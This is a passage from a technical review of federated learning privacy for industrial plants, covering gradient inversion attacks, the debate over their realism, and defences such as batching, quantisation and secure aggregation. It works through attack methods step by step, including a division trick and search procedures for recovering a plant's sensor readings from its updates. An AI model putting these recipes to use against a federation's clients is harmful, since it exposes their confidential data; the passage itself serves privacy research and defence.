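Chen, Guo, Becker, Khan, Rahman and their colleagues present federated learning as a way to protect sensitive data. The five groups inferred this protection from the design and did not try to recover any data from what the clients sent.

| System | Setting | What left each client |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Deployed at two plants | Compressed changes to parts of the model |
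| Guo and colleagues | Real pump data, simulated federation | Model weights, F1 scores and average vibration features |
| Becker and colleagues | Public and partner data on test computers | Changes in model weights |
| Khan and colleagues | Public data, simulated sites | Model weights |
| Rahman and colleagues | Public data from one house, simulated meters | Model weights, relayed through other meters |

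Several of these designs reveal more than their descriptions suggest. Becker and colleagues send only the difference between the new weights and the old ones "to preserve privacy during the communication". This may hinder an eavesdropper who lacks the old weights, but the server sent those out and can add the difference to them to recover the new ones.

To sort the pumps into groups, Guo and colleagues have each factory send the server averages of features such as peak vibration. They say this preserves privacy because the server never sees the features of individual machines. But the groups matched the pumps' power, with all the 280 kW pumps in one and all the 45 and 90 kW pumps in the other. Factory C had only one 280 kW pump, so its average for that group would have roughly described that one machine. Grouping raised accuracy by giving the server more information about each factory.

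Pipattaratonchai and Aueawatthanaphisut make the strongest claim. They state that secure aggregation, which shows the server only a combined update, ensures that nobody can reverse-engineer a plant's update. But they warn in their introduction that leakage during model updates can let someone reconstruct raw data. They could have run an experiment to test whether their system prevents this.

### What locality guarantees

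Under federated learning, no raw record leaves the site for training as long as the client software follows the protocol. A plant can partly check this by inspecting what its training computer sends out.

Keeping data on site does not limit what a recipient can work out from the messages the plant sends. A client could double every reading and send the results without transmitting any raw records, yet anyone could recover the originals by halving them. A model update is a far more complicated function of the readings and is much harder to reverse, but keeping the readings on site does not by itself make reversal impossible. Researchers have reconstructed training records from updates, an attack known as gradient inversion. Keeping data on site also does not determine who may receive the updates, how long they may keep them, or what they could learn by comparing one plant's updates over hundreds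 of rounds.

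## The view that model updates reveal the data behind them

A client calculates its update from its own readings, using a model the server supplied and a procedure the server knows. Many security researchers conclude that the server can often work out the readings from the update. Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, warned that an honest-but-curious server might learn clients' data this way, and others have since recovered photographs, sentences and tables of numbers. On this view, an update is a transformed copy of the data and deserves the same protection.

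### Dividing one gradient by another

Many neural networks contain fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes in every input. Neuron *i* multiplies each input $x_j$ by a weight $W_{ij}$, adds up the results and then adds a constant $b_i$, its bias:

$$z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j + b_i$$

The weights and the bias affect the loss $L$ only by changing $z_i$. If the bias goes up by 0.01, $z_i$ goes up by 0.01. If the weight $W_{ij}$ goes up by 0.01, $z_i$ goes up by 0.01 times $x_j$. The two gradients are therefore

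$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\, x_j$$

The weight gradient is the bias gradient times the input, so anyone who has both can divide and get the input back:

$$x_j = \frac{\partial L / \partial W_{ij}}{\partial L / \partial b_i}$$

The attacker does not need to know what the later layers do, because they affect both gradients through the same factor, which cancels in the division. The division fails only where that factor is zero, and one neuron with a nonzero factor is enough to recover the input. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that the input to any fully connected layer can be calculated this way, whatever its position in the network. If other layers come before it, the division returns their output rather than the original readings.

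Suppose a model with a single neuron predicts the wear of a pump bearing, on a scale from 0 to 1, from vibration, flow and temperature. The plant divides each reading by the sensor's maximum, which gives x = (0.62, 0.35, 0.80), and the measured wear is 0.90. The server has sent out the weights (0.5, -0.2, 0.1) and the bias 0.1. The plant's computer predicts

$$0.5 \times 0.62 - 0.2 \times 0.35 + 0.1 \times 0.80 + 0.1 = 0.42$$

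which is 0.48 too low. With the squared error as the loss, the bias gradient is 2 × (0.42 - 0.90) = -0.96. The weight gradient is -0.96 times each reading, or (-0.5952, -0.336, -0.768).

The plant sends these four numbers and keeps its readings. The server divides each weight gradient by the bias gradient, -0.96, and gets the readings 0.62, 0.35 and 0.80. From these, its copy of the model predicts a wear of 0.42. The bias gradient is twice the error, so the error was -0.48 and the measured wear was 0.90. If the temperature sensor's maximum is 120 °C, the server's operator now knows that the bearing was running at 96 °C and was nearly worn out.

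Sending the new weights instead of the gradient would not help, at least after a single training step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become (0.55952, -0.1664, 0.1768) and the bias becomes 0.196. The server subtracts the values it sent out and divides as before, and the learning rate cancels too.

### What averaging does to the records

Plants rarely train on one record at a time. Suppose the batch also contains a second record, (0.40, 0.55, 0.30), with a measured wear of 0.50. The model predicts 0.22 for it, so its bias gradient is -0.56 and its weight gradient is (-0.224, -0.308, -0.168). The plant sends the averages over both records, -0.76 for the bias and (-0.4096, -0.322, -0.468) for the weights. Dividing the weight averages by the bias average now gives about (0.539, 0.424, 0.616), which matches neither record.

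It is a mixture of the two. If $\delta_k$ is the bias gradient that record *k* would have produced alone, the division returns

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\, x^{(k)}, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{\delta_k}{\sum_m \delta_m}$$

The shares $\alpha_k$ always sum to one. Here they are 0.63 and 0.37 because the model made a larger error on the first record.

The server may not even notice that it has a mixture, because a single record of (0.539, 0.424, 0.616) with a wear of 0.726 would have produced exactly the same gradient, and nothing about those numbers looks wrong. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for numerical tables in general. People can see that a reconstructed photograph is garbled, but they can't check a row of numbers the same way. This has encouraged the belief that tables are safer than images. The paper disputes that belief with an attack that recovers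 records exactly, although in this attack the server alters the model it sends out.

The basic obstacle to reconstructing data from a model update is that the update provides too few equations. One neuron with three inputs yields four numbers, just enough to recover one record of three readings and a target. Two records have eight unknowns, but their averaged update still has only four numbers. In 2024, *Dealing Doubt*, by Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, still described averaging as a natural defence against an honest-but-curious server, because reconstruction attacks worked poorly on larger batches.

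But real layers have hundreds of neurons, and each mixes the records in its own proportions. Suppose another neuron in the same layer gives the two records shares of 0.25 and 0.75, so that division returns (0.455, 0.500, 0.425). The attacker now has two points, and both records must lie on the line through them. The attacker then has to find two positions on that line instead of six readings. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) uses the general form of this fact. With a batch of *B* records and at least *B* active neurons, the number of unknowns usually falls to *B* × (*B* - 1), however long each record is. For 32 vibration measurements of 800 readings each, there are 992 unknowns instead of 25,600. The attacker can usually also use this structure to work out how many records the batch contains.

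*SPEAR* (2024) showed that an honest-but-curious server can recover whole batches exactly. It relies on ReLU, a common function that keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron that outputs zero for a record contributes nothing to that record's gradient, so about half of the contributions are zero. The observed gradient can be split into separate records in infinitely many ways, and the attacker looks for the split with that many zeros. *SPEAR* could recover about 25 photographs at a time. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) report in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* that its successor, *SPEAR++* (2025), reached about 65 with a layer of 1,000 neurons but failed at 150.

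Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi went further by removing the records one at a time. If only one record in the batch activates a particular neuron, dividing that neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient returns the record exactly. The server then calculates what that record contributed to the other neurons' gradients and subtracts it. In the pump example, suppose the server has already learned the second record. It doubles the average bias gradient to get the sum, -1.52, and subtracts the second record's contribution, -0.56, which leaves -0.96. The same subtraction for the weights leaves (-0.5952, -0.336, -0.768), and dividing these by -0.96 returns the first record. In a large layer, each removal can leave other neurons activated by only one remaining record, so the process often continues.

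Subtracting a mixture by mistake would spoil every later step, so the server first runs each candidate through its own copy of the model and checks whether any label would have produced the observed bias gradient. Classification models have few labels, so the server can try them all, and none will match a mixture.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested this on a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. The server did not alter the model, and each client sent one gradient. These are the shares of each batch that the server recovered exactly:

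| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| Movement features from phone sensors | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

For photographs, a batch of 64 offered almost no protection, though the conditions favoured the attacker. The network had random, untrained weights and began with a fully connected layer, unlike many networks for image and vibration data. The fall in recovery between batches of 128 and 256 also shows that averaging still protects data once the batch is large enough for the layer.

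For a factory, it may matter more which records are recovered first. In one batch of 256 records, the server recovered 61 in five passes and then could recover no more. Most of these were unusual, since an unusual record is more likely to activate a neuron that no other record does. If sensor data behave the same way, a record from the day a bearing overheated would be the most likely to leak from a batch of otherwise normal records.

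### Guessing data until the gradients match

Networks for images and vibration often begin with convolutional layers, which slide a small filter along the signal and use the same few weights at every position. The gradient of each weight then adds up contributions from the whole signal, so even a single record arrives as a mixture and division does not separate it. Attackers can use trial and error instead. They usually follow these steps:

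1. Turn the update into a gradient. If the client sent new weights, subtract the old ones and divide by the learning rate.
2. Make up a record, for example from random numbers.
3. Run it through the model and compute the gradient it would have produced.
4. Measure the distance between this gradient and the one the client sent.
5. Change the made-up record slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, and go back to step 3.

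In symbols, the attacker looks for readings $x'$ and a target $y'$ that minimise

$$D\big(\nabla L(x', y'),\; g\big) + \lambda R(x')$$

where $g$ is the observed gradient, $D$ is a measure of distance, and $R$ is a penalty for implausible data, with a strength set by $\lambda$.

In the pump example, the distance falls as the guess improves. The observed gradient is (-0.595, -0.336, -0.768) for the weights and -0.960 for the bias, and the distance is the sum of the squared differences from it. The guesses move in large steps to keep the table short, but a program would take many small ones.

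| Guessed readings | Guessed target | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 | (-0.200, -0.200, -0.200) | -0.400 | 0.811 |
| (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | 0.90 | (-0.600, -0.600, -0.600) | -1.200 | 0.156 |
| (0.60, 0.40, 0.70) | 0.90 | (-0.612, -0.408, -0.714) | -1.020 | 0.012 |
| (0.62, 0.35, 0.80) | 0.90 | (-0.595, -0.336, -0.768) | -0.960 | 0 |

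Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this attack in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), using the squared distance and no penalty. Starting from random noise, they recovered small photographs almost pixel for pixel. Their average squared error was under 0.03 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method. They also recovered sentences from a language model, one of them nearly word for word after 30 rounds of adjustment.

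Their attack was limited to batches of up to eight images and resolutions of up to 64 by 64 pixels. The networks had random weights, and Zhu and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smoother function because the search uses the derivative of the gradient. Swapping two records in a batch does not change the average gradient, so a batch of eight has 40,320 equally good solutions, one for each order of the records, and the search moves back and forth between them. Adjusting one record at a time made it converge.

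Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, showed that the label can be computed directly from the gradients, without a search. Suppose a model classifies a machine's condition as normal, worn bearing or imbalance, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the bearing is worn, the bias gradients in the last layer are (0.5, -0.7, 0.2) under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Each gradient is the predicted probability, with one subtracted for the correct class, so only the correct class has a negative value. When an update comes from a single record, the server can therefore read the diagnosis from it without recovering any of the vibration signal. In a factory, the diagnosis may well be the most sensitive part of the record.

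Geiping and colleagues changed the distance measure to cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two gradients and ignores their lengths. The direction depends on the data, while the length depends on how wrong the model was and shrinks as training goes on. In the pump example, a measured wear of 0.66 instead of 0.90 would have halved every number in the gradient, even with the same readings.

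This made the attack work on more realistic networks. Geiping and colleagues scored reconstructions by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a higher score means a closer copy. On a deep, trained network, the older method scored 6.9 decibels and theirs scored 13.95. But on the small untrained network that earlier researchers had used, the older method did far better, scoring 46.25 against 18. They also recovered recognisable photographs from a network with 152 layers. From the average gradient of 100 small images, they recovered a handful that a person could recognise. A plant that relied on such averaging could not choose which of its records would be recoverable.

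Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, tried to calculate how much batches hinder such a search. They derived an upper limit on the reconstruction error. Part of this limit grows with the square root of the batch size and of the image resolution, so quadrupling the batch size would double that part. The derivation assumes that the distance has a single lowest point. That assumption fails if two records in the batch have the same label, because swapping them gives a second answer that is just as good. The square-root relationship is therefore better treated as a rough tendency than as a safety margin.

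### Prior knowledge and generative models

Very different records can produce nearly the same gradient, so an attacker needs some way to choose between them. Geiping and colleagues penalised images in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply, since real photographs are mostly smooth. Other attackers reject guesses that do not match the averages some networks store about the data passing through them. For a temperature series, an attacker could reject guesses in which a heavy machine warms by 30 degrees in a second.

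The quality of a reconstruction also depends on the attack's starting point. In *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that starting from plain colours or repeated patterns led to faster and better reconstructions than starting from random noise. Their theoretical best case was to start from a real example of the same class. An outsider who attacks a plant's updates would seldom have one, but a pump maker has plenty of recordings of worn bearings from its own test benches.

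Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, replaced simple rules with a generative model, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic image. The attacker searches for the short list instead of the image:

$$\min_{z}\; D\big(\nabla L(G(z), y),\; g\big)$$

Here $G$ is the generator and $z$ is the list. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, while the list may have only a few hundred, and every guess already looks like a photograph. Jeon and colleagues also found that an attacker with no suitable training images can train the generator on gradients from successive rounds, such as those a factory would send.

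Searches of this kind can return realistic but incorrect results. Guo, Wang and colleagues found that they recover the general content of an image but not the original. A generator trained on recordings of healthy pumps would probably produce another recording of a healthy pump, but a competitor wants to know how this particular pump differs from the rest. Attacks that rely on a generator may therefore threaten a plant less than the quality of the images suggests.

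*Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) skips the search by training a model to translate gradients directly into records. The server has the shared model, so it can compute gradients on any similar data and produce as many pairs of gradients and records as it needs for training. This simple attack defeated defences, including compression, that had worked well against earlier attacks. A plant that counted compression like ENN's as a privacy measure would therefore be taking a risk.

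Since 2025, researchers have often used diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic data step by step. Reconstructions from large batches are usually noisy, so *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to clean them up. The attacker first reconstructs public images from their gradients, then trains the model to turn these noisy reconstructions into the originals. Carletti and colleagues applied the method to updates computed from up to 256 images of 224 by 224 pixels. It made reconstructions up to 46% more similar to the originals on DreamSim, a measure designed to agree with human judgement.

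Researchers have also extended the attacks to updates that look safer. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an attack on gradients that the client has added noise to. The attack uses the observed gradient to steer each step of a diffusion model. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) applies the generator method to low-rank fine-tuning, in which clients train a small add-on to a large model and send only that. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), attackers can now combine what leaks over several rounds.

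Almost all of these methods require some knowledge of the victim's data. Carletti and colleagues assume that whoever runs the server knows the model, the learning rate, the batch size, the number of local steps and the type of data, and has a similar dataset. An outsider might struggle to find a similar dataset in industry, because companies publish few recordings of their machines. An equipment vendor that runs the federation would have all of this through its normal business.

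### Treating an update like the readings

Geiping and colleagues titled their paper's broader impact discussion "Federated Learning does not guarantee privacy". Diana and colleagues write that gradients keep a "significant imprint" of the training data. Researchers who take this view think it hardly matters that the readings stay on site, because the server may be able to calculate them from the updates it receives, without breaking in or leaving a trace.

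An update is also large enough to hold a great deal of data. A full gradient of ENN's fault model has 29 million numbers, whereas a batch of 32 three-axis vibration measurements like those Becker and colleagues used has 76,800. A plant therefore cannot assume that an update is too small to contain its data, although size alone does not make an update reversible.

"Copy" is too strong a word for many updates, however. An attack cannot separate two records from a single neuron, and even the best attack on an unaltered model recovered less than a fifth of the photographs in a batch of 256. Most of the evidence also comes from images, and Geiping and colleagues suggest that image classification may be especially vulnerable. Separate evidence is needed on whether the attacks recover sensor series and whether they still work after ordinary training with many local steps.

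A better argument for this view is that attacks improve. In 2019 the best attack could handle eight small images. By 2026 an honest-but-curious server could recover nearly all of a batch of 128 larger ones, at least under favourable conditions. A server that keeps its clients' updates can try each new method on them, so a failed attack today is weak evidence that an update is harmless. Process measurements lose some of their value within a few years, but a recipe or a machine's operating limits may not.

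Researchers who regard updates as copies of the data would go further than the assessment that European data protection authorities ask for, and would protect every update unless someone has shown that it is safe. A plant would then encrypt updates, limit who can see them, and apply the same confidentiality terms to them as to the readings. Those terms might also strengthen a trade-secret claim. The contract could require the server's operator to delete each update after use. This should be easy, because in basic FedAvg the server no longer needs a client's update after computing the average.

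## The view that these attacks fail against real training

Sceptics accept that a server can sometimes reconstruct training records from an update, but doubt that it can do so from the updates an ordinary federation produces. Researchers have mostly attacked a single training step on a few small images, using an untrained model and side knowledge that a real server might lack. Du and colleagues tested several leading attacks under more ordinary conditions and called them "notably constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". In *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024) ran nine attacks against simulated federations and concluded that none could expose clients' images unless the attacker tampered with the model or broke the rules of training.

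### What the attacker has to know

Du and colleagues rank the assumptions behind the attacks on six levels, according to how easily a server could meet them.

| Level | What the attacker has or does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The update, the model, the size of a record and the number of records | The 2019 attack *Deep Leakage from Gradients* |
| 1 | General knowledge of such data | Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar |
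| 2 | The distribution of the client's data | Similar recordings, used to train a generator |
| 3 | The client's training settings | Learning rate, batch size, number of passes |
| 4 | Statistics of the client's batches | Averages that some networks store and upload with the update |
| 5 | Interference with the model or the protocol | An extra layer that separates the records |

They consider levels 0 and 1 easy to meet and levels 2 to 4 strong. They dismiss level 5 as unrealistic because they expect clients to notice.

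This ranking fits phones better than factories. A pump maker that runs a federation for its customers already has similar recordings (level 2), and it knows the training settings (level 3) unless each plant chooses its own. In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, a reply to the sceptics, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that an ordinary server has access to the learning rate and batch size. That is realistic for a vendor that writes the software, but much less so for a thief who has only copied some updates.

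### Why several local steps hide the records

The one-neuron pump model, with a learning rate of 0.1, shows the difficulty. Suppose the plant trains first on the record (0.62, 0.35, 0.80), with a wear of 0.90, then on the record (0.40, 0.55, 0.30), with a wear of 0.50, and sends only the final weights.

The first step changes the weights to (0.55952, -0.1664, 0.1768) and the bias to 0.196. The server could reverse this step by division if it saw the result, but the plant goes straight on to the second record without sending the result. The model now predicts a wear of 0.381 for that record, up from 0.22 with the original weights. The record's bias gradient is therefore -0.237 instead of -0.56.

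The server receives the weights (0.569, -0.153, 0.184) and the bias 0.220. It subtracts these from the values it sent out and divides by the learning rate, which gives (-0.690, -0.467, -0.839) for the weights and -1.197 for the bias. Dividing the weight values by the bias value gives (0.576, 0.390, 0.701), which matches neither record. If the plant had put both records in one batch, the server would also have got a mixture, but it could have tested its guesses using the weights the plant used, which it would have known. Here it can't do the same because the second gradient depends on weights that never left the plant.

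In general, after *U* steps the server can calculate only a sum:

$$\frac{w_0 - w_U}{\eta} = g_1(w_0) + g_2(w_1) + \dots + g_U(w_{U-1})$$

The attacker knows $w_0$ and $w_U$ but none of the weights in between. Du and colleagues prove, for a simple classifier, that the terms after the first push the reconstruction away from the true record, and that the error grows as they accumulate.

The proof covers an attacker who works backwards from the model's output, but not one who uses division in the first layer. If the plant had trained twice on the first record alone, both gradients would have been multiples of the same readings, and division would still have returned exactly 0.62, 0.35 and 0.80. Local steps hide data mainly by mixing different records under weights the server cannot see, so repeating the same record hides much less.

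To measure the effect, Du and colleagues attacked an 18-layer network after one to eight training steps on the same four or eight small photographs. They scored the reconstructed images with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different two images look. A lower score means a closer match, and they treat any image scoring above 0.1 as unrecognisable.

| Images | Attack | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
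| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 from CIFAR-10 | Direct search | 0.019 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| 4 from CIFAR-10 | Search with a generator | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.155 | 0.198 |
| 8 from CIFAR-100 | Direct search | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.117 | 0.227 |
| 8 from CIFAR-100 | Search with a generator | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.121 | 0.185 |

Every attack had failed by the fourth step. They also failed when the client made one pass through ten different batches, and knowing the batch size hardly helped. On CIFAR-10, direct search scored 0.143 with it and 0.145 without it.

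Even after a single training step, the attacks worked well only on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30. They also tended to lose important details. In photographs of clocks, they recovered the outline of the clock but not the time. This might reassure a plant's operators, since a rival gains little from learning only the general shape of a pump's vibration signal.

Averages can hide exceptions, however. With batches of 100 images, the generator attack recovered only 0.1% of the images, but it recovered the most exposed one in 8.75% of attempts. Du and colleagues regard that as unreliable, but the risk might still matter to a plant whose most exposed record came from the day of an accident.

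Zhu and colleagues reached similar results with a fuller simulation, in which 100 clients each held about 500 small photographs and made one training pass over them in batches of 10. The attack from *Deep Leakage from Gradients* produced uninterpretable images. The cosine-similarity attack of Geiping and colleagues produced a few vaguely recognisable images, but when each client had ten times as much data, it produced only blocks of colour.

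One attack did produce clear pictures, using a generator pre-trained on other images. But the pictures became clearer when clients had more data or trained for longer, which should have made the attack harder. Zhu and colleagues suspected that the pictures weren't recovered from the clients' data. They repeated the attack with an untrained generator and got nothing meaningful, so the clear pictures had come mostly from the generator's own training data. Anyone who judges an attack by how realistic its output looks could mistake such pictures for recovered data.

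### Early rounds and processed updates

An attack's success also depends on how far training has progressed. Du and colleagues trained nine image networks for 100 rounds among five clients and attacked each network in every round. Reconstructions from one network, VGG-11, were good at first, but after about 15 rounds their peak signal-to-noise ratio stayed below 10 decibels, too low to reveal anything useful.

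Du and colleagues explain this by measuring how sharply the gradient changes when the input changes slightly. In an untrained model it changes smoothly, so an attacker can get closer to the real image by gradually adjusting a guess. In a trained model it changes abruptly, and the search gets stuck. The attacks became less effective as the model's accuracy increased.

This should reassure a phone user more than a factory. A phone may never take part in the early rounds, but a factory in a small federation takes part in every round, usually with the same records. If the operator reconstructs a record in round 2, it doesn't matter that the attack would fail in round 50. The plants could avoid the most exposed stage by starting from a model already trained on public data, although the gain may be modest. In tests by Fan and colleagues on medical images, reconstructions from a batch of 32 scored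 19.62 decibels with random starting weights and 17.73 with pre-trained ones.

The sceptics' third finding is that ordinary processing of updates defeats the attacks. Many federated systems quantise their updates, which means rounding each number to one of a few levels to save bandwidth. Suppose the pump plant rounds the gradient from its first record to the nearest of -1, -0.5, 0 and 0.5, which takes two bits per number. The weight gradient (-0.5952, -0.336, -0.768) becomes (-0.5, -0.5, -1), and the bias gradient, -0.96, becomes -1. Dividing the first by the second now gives (0.5, 0.5, 1.0) instead of (0.62, 0.35, 0.80), so the server's operator would think the bearing was at 120 °C when it was at 96 °C.

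Du and colleagues tested quantisation and three other kinds of processing in a simulated federation of 100 clients. They gave the victim only ten images, to make the attack easier. On one combination of network and dataset, two-bit quantisation stopped the attacks and reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. Keeping only the largest entries of the update also mostly worked, as did adding noise. Clipping, which caps the size of the update, had almost no effect on the attacks.

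Quantisation also withstood an attack designed for processed updates. But in judging the defences, Du and colleagues counted accuracy losses of up to 30% as acceptable, and few plants would tolerate losses that large. Their case for quantisation is much stronger than their case for the general claim that simple processing is enough.

### Attacks designed for ordinary training

Most of the attacks that the sceptics tested treat the whole update as one gradient. Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*, built an attack that simulates the client's local training instead. The attacker makes up a full set of local records, runs the client's training program on them, compares the final weights with those the client sent, and adjusts the records to reduce the difference. The simulation also gives the attacker estimates of the intermediate weights, which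 the client does not send.

The attacker first uses the weights before and after training to estimate how many records the client has of each class. The client also goes through the same records in every pass, though in a different order, so the average of all the made-up images should be the same in each pass. The attacker penalises guesses whose averages differ between passes.

Dimitrov and colleagues tested this on 100 clients with 50 images each, either handwritten characters (FEMNIST) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-100). They counted an image as recovered if its signal-to-noise ratio passed a set threshold.

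| Local training on 50 images | Steps | Characters recovered | Photographs recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 pass, batches of 5 | 10 | 37.2% | 5.0% |
| 10 passes, batches of 10 | 50 | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| 10 passes, batches of 5 | 100 | 48.5% | 46.0% |
| 10 passes, batches of 1 | 500 | 21.4% | 6.7% |

After 100 steps, an attack that treated the update as one gradient recovered only 7.2% of the characters and 0.6% of the photographs. Most of the improvement over this attack came from imitating the training.

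In these results, going from 10 steps to 50 raised recovery because the client used each image ten times instead of once, so more steps do not always mean more safety. The results are still broadly consistent with the sceptics' data. Du and colleagues tested different batches over a single pass, and Dimitrov and colleagues also recovered only 5% of the photographs with a single pass. A plant can therefore judge its risk better from how many different records go into an update, and how often the training repeats them, than from the number of steps alone.

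The estimate of class counts may matter even more to a factory. After 100 steps, about 5 of the 50 estimated labels were wrong. If the classes were types of fault, the server's operator would know roughly how many bearing failures and how many misaligned shafts the plant had recorded.

The attack had favourable conditions, because the network was small and untrained and the attacker knew the number of images, the batch size and the number of passes. Zhu and colleagues included it among their nine attacks, and it failed when each client had about 500 images. When they cut the number of images to about 50 and used a network with one hidden layer, the attack recovered good copies of them.

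Zhu and colleagues consider that exception unimportant because such a simple network classified only 51% of one set of photographs correctly, compared with 86% for an 18-layer network. Their argument is sound for photographs, but a maintenance model that takes in a dozen readings may well be a small, fully connected network, and it would be quite ordinary for a plant to have only 50 labelled faults.

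### Whether the information is missing or merely hard to find

Fan and colleagues argue that earlier attacks failed because they searched badly. In their view, the sceptics' explanation, that very different images produce gradients too similar for an attacker to tell apart, is rarely the problem. When one earlier attack stopped, the gradient of its guess was still 0.15 to 0.2 away from the real one. Adding visible noise to the real image moved its gradient by less than 0.1. The attack had therefore stopped before it found any image, right or wrong, that matched the gradient.

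Their own attack, FedLeak, makes the search easier in two ways. It matches only the half of the gradient entries with the largest values, which carry most of the information about the input. It also looks a short distance ahead before each adjustment and takes a smaller step if the direction is about to reverse.

Fan and colleagues reviewed published applications and software libraries, mainly in medicine, to choose realistic conditions. Typical batches had 16 to 64 records, and clients most often trained for either one step or one full pass. Sceptics are therefore only partly right to call single-step training artificial.

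The hardest test without defences used tissue images from lung and colon cancer. Each of 100 clients held 200 images and trained a ten-layer network that was pretrained on other images. One pass through a client's images in batches of 16 took about 12 steps. The scores below are signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, where a higher score means a closer reconstruction.

| Local steps | FedLeak | Best earlier attack |
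| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18.40 | 11.33 |
| 4 | 15.57 | 10.88 |
| 12 | 13.55 | 10.43 |

Three volunteers also compared the reconstructions with the originals and found a strong match for 20.4% of the images, versus 0.35% for the earlier attack. That would be about 39 images for a client that used 192 in an update. The attack took about 20 minutes on one high-end consumer graphics card and needed no data similar to the client's.

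Fan and colleagues describe this as high-fidelity reconstruction, which fits the single-step results better than the 12-step ones. By their own scale, a score of 13.55 means an attacker can make sense of only a small portion of the images. They also concede that extra local steps are an effective precaution, since going from 1 step to 12 sharply reduced reconstruction quality and lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

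Fan and colleagues disagree with the sceptics about quantisation. In their single-step tests it was the only defence that clearly stopped FedLeak, but it left the model useless, with an accuracy of about 10%. Both results may be right, because Fan and colleagues tested 4 bits and 1 bit per number but nothing in between, while Du and colleagues got their best-documented result with 2 bits, on other images and against weaker attacks. Until someone tests FedLeak against two-bit updates, a plant should not rely on quantisation alone.

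### What survives of the sceptics' case

The sceptics are right that an honest-but-curious server would struggle to recover much from a plant that trains a large, well-trained model on thousands of varied records and sends one update per pass. The replies show that this protection weakens when a plant has few records, repeats them many times or joins at the start of training. Industrial plants often have few labelled faults and join in the first round, so they cannot assume that the sceptics' results apply to them.

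A plant can make training safer by using more records per update, making fewer passes over them, starting from a pre-trained model and rounding its updates coarsely. Each measure reduces accuracy somewhat or requires some extra communication, and none guarantees privacy, because all of them have been tested only against the attacks known at the time.

An attack that is easy to defend against can still succeed if a federation has not set up the defence. Fan and colleagues cite a review of 89 medical applications, most of which did not actively defend against attacks. Only six used differential privacy, a formal method of adding noise.

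### Attacks outside the laboratory

Both sides ran these experiments on public datasets with simulated clients, including the tests that Zhu and colleagues describe as a "real FL environment". The results therefore concern what a server's operator could do, not whether any operator has done it to a working federation. A lack of reported cases would not show that none has.

Clients cannot detect an honest-but-curious operator, so they would have nothing to report. Dragos could trace VOLTZITE because the group had to work inside its victims' systems, but a vendor could run FedLeak overnight on its own computers and would have no reason to publish the result. If a plant later lost a negotiation to a well-informed customer, its managers would probably suspect an employee first.

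A lack of reported attacks would be slightly stronger evidence about outside thieves, because investigators sometimes catch them. Even then, the most likely explanation would be that thieves can more easily steal the readings directly. Few real chemical plants use federated learning so far, and the absence of known attacks on so few systems would be weak evidence that hundreds would be safe.

A lack of cases of these attacks would still be a reason not to overstate the threat. A plant with a small security budget should first protect the operational systems that groups such as VOLTZITE already copy data from.

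## The view that only hidden updates and added noise protect data

Large batches, coarse rounding and pre-trained models defeat many of today's attacks, but they set no limit on what a better attack could recover. Designers of large federated systems and standards bodies such as NIST therefore consider keeping data on site a useful start, but think protection has to come from mechanisms with a stated guarantee, so that a plant knows what an attacker cannot learn and under what assumptions.

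NIST sets out this position in a series of posts written with the UK government. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* says that federated learning seems a perfect fit for privacy only "at first glance". *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* says that FedAvg alone does not provide input privacy, because the server receives every client's update. NIST distinguishes input privacy from output privacy, which limits what people can learn from the trained model, and holds that a complete system needs both.

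Google's engineers have moved further from the original idea. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, define federated learning by clients' control over their data, the programs that may process the data, and how those programs anonymise the results. This definition does not require the data to stay on the client's device, and in Google's newest system the data leave it.

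### Masks that cancel in the sum

To compute an average, the server needs only the sum of the clients' updates. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives it the sum and hides the parts. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, designed the version on which many later ones build. Its core has four steps:

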